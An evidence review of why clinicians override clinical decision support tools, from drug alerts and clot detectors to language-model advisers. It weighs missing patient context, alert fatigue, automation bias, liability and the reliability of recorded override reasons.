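Bowen, Bhat and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Performance on Preventive Health Quality Measures Using Clinical Decision Support*, measured how much difference such facts make. Their software let clinicians report preventive care that patients had received elsewhere. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of patients who seemed to be missing a service in the health system's own data but had already received it.

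| Service | Done, by the system's own data | Done, counting care elsewhere | Apparent omissions that were not omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 73% | 82% | 33% |
| Colorectal cancer screening | 58% | 70% | 29% |
| Breast cancer screening | 69% | 75% | 19% |
| Cervical cancer screening | 53% | 62% | 19% |
| Osteoporosis screening | 72% | 75% | 11% |

A clinician who dismissed every vaccine reminder based on the system's own data would therefore have been right about a third of the time, without using any medical judgement. Clinicians entered medical exceptions and patients' own reasons for going without a service in less than 3% of cases. For these services, missing records of completed care seem to have mattered more than decisions against the advice. However, the figures rely on clinicians' reports, and some clinicians may have reported care elsewhere because a patient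 vaguely remembered it.

### When the tool has the wrong facts

A tool can also give bad advice because someone entered the patient's details incorrectly. Bouaud and colleagues studied 394 decisions by breast cancer boards at three hospitals that used OncoDoc2. The decisions complied with the guideline in 86.8% of cases but with the tool in only 75.4%. The two rates should match for a tool that applies the guideline, but they differed because, in 21.3% of decisions, data-entry errors led OncoDoc2 to recommend something the guideline did not.

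Those percentages amount to about 97 overrides at these hospitals. In about 66 of them, or roughly two thirds, the board rejected advice based on wrong data, and in about 55 of those 66 it still chose a treatment that the guideline recommended. A researcher with only the tool's log would have counted all 97 as departures from the guideline.

This is some of the best evidence that overrides can make up for a tool's poor information, because the guideline provides a check that doesn't depend on the doctors' explanations. It is weaker evidence that the tool was at fault, since OncoDoc2 had a place for the correct facts and its users filled it in wrongly. The boards still followed the incorrect advice in 18 decisions, or 4.6% of the total, a failure that Bouaud and colleagues classify as automation bias.

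### Facts without their meaning

A tool's data can be accurate but lack the context needed to interpret them for a particular patient. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs, test results and similar data, and gives everyone in a group the same advice. It treats these groups as "memoryless", so a patient's history affects the advice only if it shows in her current data. A woman whose blood pressure has been falling all night can end up in the same group as one whose pressure is recovering.

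Physicians report that they rely heavily on this kind of history. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians, who rated the importance of earlier visits at 4.46 out of 5 on average. In interviews, a senior lung specialist described picking out a finding because it didn't fit the expected course of the illness, even when other results were more abnormal. A trainee described reasoning from the absence of an expected change, such as improvement after treatment. To detect that absence, a tool would need an estimate of how the patient should be doing by then.

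This evidence is limited because Yi and colleagues interviewed only four physicians, and both the survey and the interviews recorded how physicians think they reason. People who explain a decision afterwards can make it sound more careful than it was. Meehl's objection also applies, since the feeling that a patient's history makes her an exception is what leads experts to see too many broken legs.

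Clinicians' responses to an asthma tool in British general practices show how hard it can be to tell whether a clinician is interpreting a case well or following a habit. For *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care*, Morton, Santillo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians about software that combines a patient's symptoms and recent attacks with a breath test for airway inflammation. Some thought the software did not account for the patient's anxiety, changes in exercise or the time of year.

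One nurse decided not to reduce some patients' treatment. She knew how long it had taken to get their asthma under control, the Covid-19 pandemic was ongoing, and nobody could predict how bad the coming flu season would be. She planned to consider a reduction in the spring. Although the algorithm could access the date, it had no rule linking the season to the risk of reducing medication.

Her reasons are sensible and specific. But a general practitioner in the same study described a wider reluctance among patients and staff to reduce a stable patient's treatment, because they see little to gain from it. Either motive would have led to the same override, and the interviews did not track whether the caution helped the patients.

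Developers and clinicians may also disagree about what counts as a good tool. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians valued new insights that took account of context, while the developers prioritised performance measures. A developer can raise a tool's accuracy score on recorded data without learning which facts the records leave out.

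### Missing context that was not missing

Clinicians can also be wrong about what a tool has taken into account. In the asthma study, the software advised one nurse to check that other factors that might be worsening the patient's symptoms had been dealt with. She thought this was generic advice that ignored the breath test, so she set it aside and focused on the test result. In fact, the tool had used the result. The algorithm recommends looking for causes other than the asthma itself when a patient has poorly controlled symptoms but little inflammation.

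If the nurse had chosen from a menu of reasons, she might honestly have picked "advice does not consider test result". A researcher would then have counted her override as missing context, although the only thing missing was an explanation on her screen.

Another clinician overrode advice to increase a patient's medication because the patient reported few symptoms, and concluded that the breath test must be wrong. This may have been correct, since such tests do give false positives. But the test is meant to detect inflammation that symptoms don't reveal, and the clinician had dismissed the only evidence the tool added to the patient's own account.

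Morton and colleagues responded by rewording the advice to explain how the tool had arrived at it and to acknowledge apparent conflicts, for example when a patient felt well but the test showed inflammation. If overrides fell after a change like this, with no new data going into the tool, that would suggest clinicians had misjudged what information it used. The interviews were not designed to measure whether overrides fell.

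### What language models change

Language models can use free text, which older tools mostly could not. They can use a mammogram result typed into a note, or a letter that mentions bleeding in the eye, without anyone having to code it. This should reduce the number of unread facts in the record more than it reduces the other two kinds of missing context. Some will remain, because a model still cannot read another hospital's records unless someone gives it access.

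The models can also do some of the interpreting. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through open-ended questions about managing patients. Those who used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored higher than those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 on its own scored about the same as the physicians who used it. This makes it hard to maintain that software cannot weigh a patient's circumstances when someone has written them out.

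Real records are messier than test cases. Rahdari and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 which found that models did worse with long, unstructured notes and incomplete context, and that changing the order of the information could change their answers. Newer models may handle both problems better, but no model can recover a patient's history from notes that omit it.

Yi and colleagues give reasons to expect such omissions. Physicians told them that notes mostly record conclusions and leave out doubts, rejected diagnoses and how a judgement changed. AI-written notes may make this worse. Physicians who used them rated how well the notes matched their own reasoning at 2.54 out of 5 on average, and some feared that a tidy summary would hide an unresolved question. If one model writes the note and another later gives advice based on it, the second will lack whatever the first left out.

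Facts that nobody records are the most likely to remain missing from the tool. Software that listens to the consultation can pick up some of them, such as a bleed the patient mentions or her refusal of a drug, but not those that nobody says aloud. The senior lung specialist described becoming worried by the combination of a patient's appearance, pace and effort in breathing before being able to explain why. A patient's wishes can also go unspoken, as the Dutch lung cancer specialists found.

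Clinicians could type these facts in themselves. In Rahdari and colleagues' study, 12 clinicians worked through written cases using language models and readily gave the models plenty of detail. But that detail was already in the case descriptions, whereas in a clinic they would have to put their own impressions into words. Most treated the model as a reference book, scanned its reply for something that confirmed their view and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist and asked them to write it a formal clinical note, as they would when consulting a colleague.

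## The view that habit, overload, fear or misjudgement explains many overrides

On a third view, clinicians override many recommendations without considering the individual patient. They may be running late, have closed the same warning many times before, doubt that they can do what it recommends, dislike taking advice from software or fear a lawsuit, and they would have done the same with a different patient. On the other two views, the clinician has thought about the patient and declines the advice for the patient's sake or because of something the tool doesn't know.

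The best evidence for this view is variation in overrides that facts about patients cannot easily explain. If doctors follow advice less as a shift goes on, colleagues with similar patients override at very different rates, or overrides fall after coaching, the cause probably lies with the clinicians or their working conditions.

| Cause | How it leads to an override | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
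| Alert fatigue | Clinicians see so many useless alerts that they stop reading them | Overrides rise with the number of alerts and with repetition, even for important alerts |
| Lack of skill or confidence | The clinician misjudges the case, or doubts that they can carry out the advice | Overrides cluster among certain clinicians and tasks, and fall with training |
| Distrust of algorithms | The clinician gives advice less weight because software produced it | Clinicians follow the same advice more often if they think a person wrote it |
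| Fear of liability | The clinician picks the course that would be easier to defend in court | Overrides depend on whether the tool advises doing more or doing less |

If missing context were the main cause, overrides would be more common for patients with unusual histories, regardless of which clinician was on duty or how many alerts had come before.

### Too many alerts and too little time

Alert fatigue can begin as a sensible habit. If nine warnings in ten are useless, a clinician who closes them all unread saves time and is right nine times in ten. But the clinician also closes the useful one, because it looks much like the others.

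*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* supports the prediction about volume and repetition. Clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones, but the researchers found no separate effect of workload.

Doctors often blame lack of time. Sittig and colleagues surveyed 110 primary care doctors at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, an American health plan. Eighty per cent said they were less willing to accept an alert when running late, and 84% said they fell 20 minutes or more behind at least some of the time. Fifty-nine per cent said they were less likely to accept a reminder for preventive care when the patient had come in with an acute problem. That may be good judgement, since a vaccine can usually wait until the patient feels better.

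The survey relied on doctors' self-reports, and its findings on lateness are inconsistent. In the results section, doctors who often ran late accepted alerts about as often as other doctors, but the discussion section reports a strong link between running late and accepting fewer safety alerts.

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a trial that directly measured doctors' use of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, over four weeks in a hospital emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one with the tool, and that use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. It also reports that each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of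 patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% four hours later and for 10% after eight hours.

Bad advice probably doesn't explain the decline, because expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Missing context doesn't explain it well either, since a doctor who hasn't opened the tool cannot know what its advice for that patient leaves out.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue, but the trial measured hours on shift, and doctors later in a shift may also have more patients. Their odds of using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they were to some extent choosing where it was worth their time. Because the trial measured whether doctors opened the tool, it provides no evidence about how often tired doctors reject advice they have read.

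### Radiologists and a clot detector

Over five years, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed how radiologists responded to a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one hospital system between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites adopted the software between August 2019 and July 2022, and a little over half the scans were taken after its introduction.

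The software examines each scan as it enters the queue. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and shows an orange alert with a picture marking the suspicious area. In practice, the alert nearly always reached radiologists after they had opened the scan, so it worked as a second check.

Radiologists agreed with the software on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not, but this gap doesn't prove that they distrusted its flags. Only about one scan in ten shows a clot, so a radiologist who never looked at the software would still agree with most of its negative results. Across all scans, the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. The software alone found a clot in 1.7% of scans, and the radiologist alone in 1.6%.

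#### Differences between readers

Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% in the first year to zero by the fifth. The 95th-percentile rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50%.

Patient context does not easily explain why clinicians with similar patients override at very different rates. If two radiologists each receive 100 flagged scans from the same emergency department, and 15 of each 100 flags are wrong for reasons the software cannot detect, both should reject about 15. If one rejects 50, at least 35 of those rejections are mistakes, and if the other rejects two, that radiologist has accepted at least 13 false alarms. Such a wide spread shows that some readers are making errors, but it cannot be used alone to identify which readers they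 are.

The argument depends on radiologists receiving similar patients, which is plausible in an emergency department, where a scan may go to whoever is on duty. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use this near-random assignment in later work, but the radiologists they compared worked at eight sites with different rates of clots.

Some of the spread in rejection rates is also due to chance. The quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans read a median of seven each, and the software flagged only about 11% of scans. A radiologist who rejects one of two flags has a rejection rate of 50%, but that is almost no evidence about their habits.

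Comparing groups of readers partly avoids this problem. Women rejected an average of 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, and differences between their patients are unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap was only just statistically significant, and the researchers compared several characteristics, so it could be due to chance. Years of experience had no clear relation to how often readers rejected flags, which is evidence against the idea that novices make most of the rejections.

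Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, differences small enough to be due to chance. If tiredness were a major cause of rejection, one might expect the night rate to be the highest. However, a night shift is only a rough measure of tiredness, since some radiologists may have just come on duty.

#### Two ways to reject a flag

The software also recorded whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the picture of the suspected clot before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

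| Average share of flags inspected with the cursor | Average share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19% |
| 18% | 12% |
| 26% | 9% |
| 45% | 19% |

The group that inspected flags least and the group that inspected them most had the same rejection rate, but their reasons may have differed. The researchers suggest that those who inspected least mostly relied on their own reading and passed over the alerts, while those who inspected most examined the software's evidence and found reasons to doubt it.

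Cursor movements do not show what someone was thinking, so this explanation is an interpretation. A radiologist who ignored the alert image might still have studied the full scan closely, so skipping it is less worrying than skipping a drug warning, where the clinician may have made no other check.

#### What later scans showed

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had software support, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days. For some of these patients, the software had flagged a clot on the first scan but the radiologist had called it clear. In this group, the software and the radiologist both called the second scan clear in 65.4% of cases and both found a clot in 30.8%.

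The first figure suggests that many rejections were right, and the second that some were wrong. But a clot could have formed or dissolved between scans, and the percentages represent only about 26 patients. Doctors presumably ordered second scans for patients who worried them, so this group may not resemble the rest.

When the radiologist had found a clot that the software had not, both found no clot on 54.2% of second scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have worked. On another 31.2%, the radiologist again saw a clot and the software did not.

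### Why rejection fell

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. The share of patients with facts missing from the software's data is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in that time.

The radiologists may have learned from finding out what happened to patients whose flags they had doubted. Those who found that the software was usually right had good reason to trust it more. If this explanation is correct, many of the early rejections were mistakes.

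Automation bias would produce the same fall in rejections. Radiologists who grew used to the software might have stopped checking it closely and accepted false alarms they would once have caught. If so, their early rejections were sound, and they later became too willing to agree with the software.

Bad advice can mislead even trained clinicians. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a trial in Lahore, led by Ihsan Qazi, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Those offered accurate suggestions throughout scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered three suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. In an American study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, and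 their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased predictions. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help. The clot software displays a similar kind of image.

To distinguish learning from automation bias, researchers would need to know which flags were correct. Radiologists who had learned would accept more of the correct flags but still reject the false ones, while those who had become too trusting would accept more of both.

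The overall diagnosis rate cannot settle the matter. Radiologists found clots in 10.1% of scans before the software arrived and 10.3% afterwards, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%. Accepting another 18% of flags would add about two diagnoses per 100 scans, an increase that the monthly variation could hide. Death rates were also roughly unchanged.

Learning, automation bias and changes in the setting may all have contributed. The developer improved how the software fitted into radiologists' screens, and five of the eight sites adopted it only in July 2020 or later. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals worried about missed diagnoses and lawsuits may have encouraged agreement.

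### Coaching in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to get its clinicians to ignore fewer warnings. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied its tool, AI Consult, over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians at each clinic to use it.

AI Consult sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at several points in a visit. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up warned of a serious problem. The clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but did not have to change the decision. The model checked the notes again when they changed.

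Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. It ran the same checks for clinicians without the tool, without showing them the results. In the first month, the share was only slightly lower for clinicians who saw the warnings than for those who did not. Penda reviewed the red warnings, judged them generally sound and concluded that clinicians were often failing to act on good advice.

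Penda's managers then began a campaign. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others every week, and teams discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care. Penda also showed each clinician their own rate of unresolved red warnings and how it compared with their colleagues', and many were surprised by where they stood. The rate of unresolved red warnings fell substantially.

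One cause of the ignored warnings was the timing of note-taking, rather than clinicians' judgement or anything about the patients. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, so the warning could appear when the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit and check the advice before sending the patient on.

The result supports the view that many of these overrides were not firm decisions, but coaching was not the only change. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the warning thresholds and rebuilt the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Its silent checks help control for the new thresholds, which applied to both groups, but not for the faster responses, which helped only clinicians who could see the warnings.

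A lower rate of unresolved warnings could also reflect deference. Penda praised clinicians for clearing red warnings, which gave those who wanted a better score a reason to follow even mistaken warnings. To check the quality of care, Korom and colleagues asked independent physicians to rate a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and the benefit grew after the first month. These results make mere deference a less likely explanation, though the raters judged only from the clinicians' notes. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

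The clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. Among those with the tool, the share of visits that set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Training that improves skill can therefore reduce overrides, because clinicians then disagree with the tool less often.

### Whether doctors distrust algorithms

Doctors may also reject advice because it came from a machine. Researchers can test this by telling some doctors that a recommendation came from AI and others that it came from a specialist, then comparing how many in each group follow it.

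*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the ​advice came from AI or a specialist.

This is evidence that these physicians, at least, had no general prejudice against algorithms. If they had, the AI label should have reduced how often they followed the advice. Doctors may still distrust a particular tool that has given bad advice before, perhaps with good reason. Advice written in answer to a consultation is also very different from a pop-up that interrupts a prescription, so the result does little to explain why doctors dismiss drug alerts.

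In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from AI and from experts without being told which was which. They could not tell the two apart and tended to prefer the AI's advice, yet 93.55% preferred whichever piece they believed an expert had written. This seems to show distrust of AI, but because the clinicians guessed the author themselves, some may have assumed that the better advice must be the expert's. Testing for distrust requires assigning the labels at random, which removes that problem.

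Doctors may care more about what colleagues think of them than about the software. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues had 276 clinicians read about a physician who used generative AI as the main basis for a decision, used it to verify one, or did not use it. Using AI could lower the physician's standing among the clinicians. A doctor who trusts the advice might therefore still hesitate to be seen relying on it.

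Clinicians can also underweight a prediction without any dislike of its source, as radiologists did in a chest X-ray experiment that found automation neglect.

### Fear of a lawsuit

Doctors have reason to worry about liability whether they follow a tool or not. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that healthcare providers in most American states remain responsible if a patient comes to harm while they are using AI. In the Dutch interviews, Mingels and Penders found that clinicians had little legal or organisational support for dealing with a tool's errors.

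A doctor who departs from an algorithm's advice may be in a worse legal position. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University in which members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

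Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each case. One did not mention AI. In the other four, software had either found or missed the abnormality, and some of these versions gave the software's error rates. When the software had found what the radiologist missed, jurors sided with the patient in 72.9% of the brain cases and 78.7% of the cancer cases. They did so less often when the software had missed it too.

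Jurors who learned how often the software was wrong were less likely to find against the radiologist, presumably because they could see why someone might reasonably reject a flag. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by some of the same researchers, who found that jurors' views of a doctor's liability depended on how AI fitted into the doctor's work. Bettelheim reports that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk, if doctors can find the time.

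These experiments concern overrides that turned out to be wrong. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm leaves no injured patient to sue. The risk of a lawsuit can still discourage radiologists from rejecting false alarms, because nobody knows at the time which alarms are false.

Suppose a radiologist is 99% sure that a flagged spot on a lung is an old scar, and thinks another scan would do the patient more harm than good. In 100 such cases, rejecting the flag would be better for about 99 patients. The other would have cancer, and that patient's lawyer could show a jury that the software had found it. Ordering all 100 scans is therefore safer for the radiologist. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

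Some legal advice also favours accepting the tool's recommendation. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, the researcher Stremitzer recommends that physicians accept AI advice to give standard treatment unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong. If the advice is unusual, he says they should use their judgement, accepting it when in doubt but acting on a strong opinion if they have one. But a clinician may first notice missing context as a weak doubt, like the worry the senior lung specialist felt before being able to explain it. A doctor who suppresses every weak doubt will follow the tool in some of the cases where it most needs correcting.

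On this evidence, fear of liability doesn't explain well why doctors reject a tool's warnings, since it gives them a reason to accept those warnings. It better explains why they override advice to do less, such as a recommendation against a scan or a drug, because a doctor who follows that advice may still be held responsible if the patient comes to harm. Few court cases have tested this liability, and the American Medical Association is lobbying for laws that would protect clinicians when AI products harm patients.

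### When the tool causes the fatigue

Defenders of the missing-context view can reasonably argue that missing context also causes alert fatigue. Clinicians stop reading alerts because so many are irrelevant, and many are irrelevant because the software ignores the patient's circumstances. Clinicians may then override alerts carelessly, out of habit.

The Kaiser doctors, for example, wanted to turn off some drug interaction warnings because outdated medication lists caused the software to warn about drugs that patients no longer took. They also described alerts that appeared while a doctor was recording a telephone call, when the patient was not there to examine or treat. The health plan responded by temporarily switching off all its preventive care reminders and re-examining the rules behind them.

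Language models can cause the same problem. Early versions of AI Consult prompted clinicians for tests that Penda's clinics could not do and for details of patients' histories that they did not routinely collect. Its designers found that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low. In testing, acknowledging a red warning could set off another check of unfinished notes, which led to a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda fixed this before the trial by changing what triggered a check.

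This reply is weaker when the advice is good. Clinicians at Penda left many red warnings unresolved, although Penda's reviewers thought most were sound, and emergency doctors stopped opening a tool whose advice was nearly always appropriate. Earlier experience with worse software might explain some of this, but so might lack of time. The clot detector flagged only about one scan in ten, so alert overload probably doesn't explain why radiologists rejected so many of its flags in the first year.

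A clinician who closes warnings unread will dismiss a sound warning about a dangerous drug as readily as a false one, so they are not correcting the tool's mistakes, even if its irrelevant alerts created the habit. A hospital could test how far the tool is to blame by removing the irrelevant alerts and leaving the important ones unchanged. If clinicians then followed the important alerts more often, the irrelevant ones had been part of the cause, but ignoring sound warnings would still have put patients at risk.

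## Whether recorded reasons can be trusted

Many hospitals ask clinicians to give a reason when they override advice, but these reasons can mislead anyone trying to find out whether the clinician knew something the tool did not. A reason may be false, for example if the clinician recorded that the patient refused the drug when the patient had not. It may also be true but unrelated to the override, because the clinician closed the alert unread and picked an answer that happened to fit.

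### How researchers collect and check reasons

Software that asks for a reason usually offers a menu, a free-text box, or both. Researchers also interview clinicians or have them think aloud, and check the answers by reading the patient's chart or asking a panel of colleagues to judge the decision.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Which of the listed reasons clinicians choose, over millions of overrides | Whether the reason is true, or what they would have said without the list |
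| Free text | Reasons that nobody thought to put on a menu | What the clinicians who wrote nothing were thinking |
| Interview or thinking aloud | The clinician's own account of the decision | Whether they reason the same way in a busy clinic |
| Chart review | Whether the record contains facts that support the decision | Facts that nobody recorded, or which fact the clinician had in mind |
| Peer review | Whether colleagues find the decision sound | Whether the patient was better off |

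Having clinicians think aloud comes closest to capturing their reasoning as it happens. In *Clinical reasoning in the context of active decision support during medication prescribing* (2017), 32 clinicians in two countries entered sets of prescriptions and said what they were thinking as drug interaction alerts appeared. Clinicians have less chance to construct explanations afterwards than they do in an interview. But they probably read alerts more carefully with a researcher listening than they would on a ward.

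Researchers also need a common way to sort the answers. The classification that Boxwala and colleagues drew up for a US federal agency has six headings:

- The advice does not apply to the patient, for example because another clinic has already done the test.
- It came at a bad moment or went to the wrong person.
- The clinician disputes the evidence behind it.
- The clinician worries about its effect on the patient's health.
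- It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values.
- It is inconvenient or not feasible.

The classification covers only the reasons people give. A reported contraindication goes under the first heading whether it was missing from the record, was there but the software could not read it, or did not exist. Boxwala and colleagues leave it to others to investigate which of these was the case. They also keep "patient refuses" apart from the six headings and discourage its use, because it does not show whether the patient feared side effects, could not afford the treatment or had some other objection.

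### What clinicians choose from menus

Clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 4.2 million drug alerts in two and a half years, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022). They selected no reason for 37.7% of these alerts. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of the comments were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

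*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko, 2007) found that 53% of the American prescribers it studied gave no clinical justification for overriding warnings about critical interactions.

But a useless reason does not imply a bad decision. When two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Saudi overrides, they judged 79% appropriate.

The menu of override reasons also affects which reasons doctors record. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some options had nothing to do with drug interactions, while many described a planned action, such as ordering a test. The menu for the kidney disease reminder that Samal and colleagues studied consisted almost entirely of such plans. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could only choose "other"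 or pick a plan that sounded reasonable. In 98 free-text comments, doctors wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that they disagreed with the recommendation, that another physician was responsible or that the reminder disrupted their work. The menu therefore partly explains why most of the overrides were recorded with a plan to check something or talk to the patient.

Clinicians often fail to keep these promises. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overridden drug interaction warnings in primary care practices in the Boston area. In 121 overrides that had passed an initial review, the clinician had chosen "will monitor as recommended". The researchers set a time limit for each test, such as three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need, and found that clinicians had ordered the monitoring in time in only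 43 of these cases. Clinicians kept promises to adjust the dose more often, in 21 of 35 cases.

In another 80 cases, clinicians chose "other" without giving an explanation, but the reviewers found a possible reason in 70 of the charts. These overrides had more support in the record than those where clinicians promised to monitor. However, the reviewers could not know whether the reasons they found were the clinicians' actual reasons.

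Even clinicians who respond correctly may have the wrong reason. In the simulation study *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts* (van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues, 2010), trainee doctors handled most alerts correctly but often reasoned incorrectly. Many planned to monitor the wrong substance. When two alerts appeared on one screen, several trainees overrode the second without noticing it. They had no true reason to give for that override, but a menu would still have let them choose one.

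### Evidence that medical exceptions are usually valid

Medical exceptions have been more reliable than the reasons clinicians choose from menus on drug alerts. In 2008, Stephen Persell of Northwestern University and colleagues studied physicians who could respond to a reminder about heart disease, diabetes or preventive care by recording why the patient should not have the recommended care. The researchers collected 650 of these exceptions and excluded 36 that were not medical, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. A panel of colleagues judged 93.6% of the remaining 614 appropriate and 3.1% inappropriate, and was uncertain about the rest.

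The high figure is due in large part to preventive care, where the panel accepted 334 exceptions and rejected two. The panel accepted about 87% of the other 278 exceptions, which were for heart disease, heart failure and diabetes. Preventive exceptions may be easier to get right. For example, it takes little judgement to see that a woman who has had both breasts removed does not need a mammogram.

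In 78 cases, the physician recorded that the patient did not have the diagnosis that triggered the reminder. If the physician was right, the tool was using incorrect information about the patient. Some of the 19 inappropriate exceptions seem to have been honest mistakes, since physicians changed the patient's care in eight of these cases after hearing from the panel.

These results describe only physicians who recorded an exception, since those who ignored the reminder left nothing to review. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* also notes the researchers' caution that the findings might differ if exceptions affected pay.

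Another study, Cardio-HIT, covered 47,075 people with coronary artery disease at five practices in 2006 and 2007. Software searched their records for four recommended drug treatments and for reasons not to give them (exceptions). The study looked at patients both with and without a reported exception. Researchers read 538 records in which the software had reported an exception and confirmed it in 92.6%.

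*Implementation of EHR-Based Strategies to Improve Outpatient CAD Care* (2012) also describes a review of 592 records in which the software had reported a failure to treat. In 74.6% of them, reviewers found a prescription or an exception that the software had missed, so only about a quarter of the apparent failures were real.

The 92.6% shows that the software and the people reading the records agreed that an exception existed, but not that the exception explained the decision. Clinicians in the study prescribed the recommended drug to many other patients who also had exceptions, so when a patient with an exception did not get the drug, the exception may not have been the reason.

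### When exceptions affect pay

Four practices near Chicago offer a test of whether the reasons physicians record change when something depends on them. Very little changed after the practices introduced reminders about four drug treatments for heart disease in July 2008. The reminders appeared behind a small yellow tab, and physicians could respond by ordering the drug or recording an exception.

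In September 2009 the practices began sending physicians monthly reports that listed patients who seemed to lack treatment. That autumn, the medical group also announced that 1.5% of physicians' pay would depend on quality measures, including these four. The score for each drug was:

patients taking the drug ÷ (eligible patients − untreated patients with an exception)

If 70 of 100 eligible patients take a drug, the score is 70%. If physicians then record exceptions for 20 of the other 30, the score rises to 87.5% (70 of 80), although no patient's treatment has changed.

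Scores and recorded exceptions rose for all four treatments, but prescribing rose only for antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin. By the end, 86.6% of eligible patients had an antiplatelet drug on their medication list and 13.2% had an exception, which produced a score of almost 100%.

The physicians do not seem to have invented most of the exceptions. Reviewers judged 87.3% of 166 medical exceptions appropriate, about the same share as for heart disease and diabetes in Persell's earlier study, where no money was at stake. Physicians may have had good reasons all along and started recording them when doing so was rewarded. If so, the number of recorded exceptions reflects the reward more than how often the tool lacks context.

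This reassurance has two gaps. The reviewers checked medical exceptions but not patient refusals, which are harder to disprove from a chart. The reports and the payment also began at almost the same time, with no comparison group, so nobody can tell which changed the physicians' behaviour.

England attached far more money to its quality targets, which determined about a quarter of general practitioners' pay. Doctors there could also exclude patients from the calculation. Exclusion rates varied widely between practices, but the median in 2008–9 was only 2.7%. Even a large payment evidently did not lead most doctors to exclude many patients.

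### How the reviewers' standard affects the result

Reviews of drug alerts produce much less consistent results than reviews of medical exceptions. Poly and colleagues list two studies of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. In one, led by Karen Nanji, reviewers judged 12% of overridden drug interaction warnings appropriate. In the other, by Slight and colleagues, the figure was 68%, even though the study covered the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often. The alerts may have differed between the studies, and the reviewers used different criteria for judging an override appropriate.

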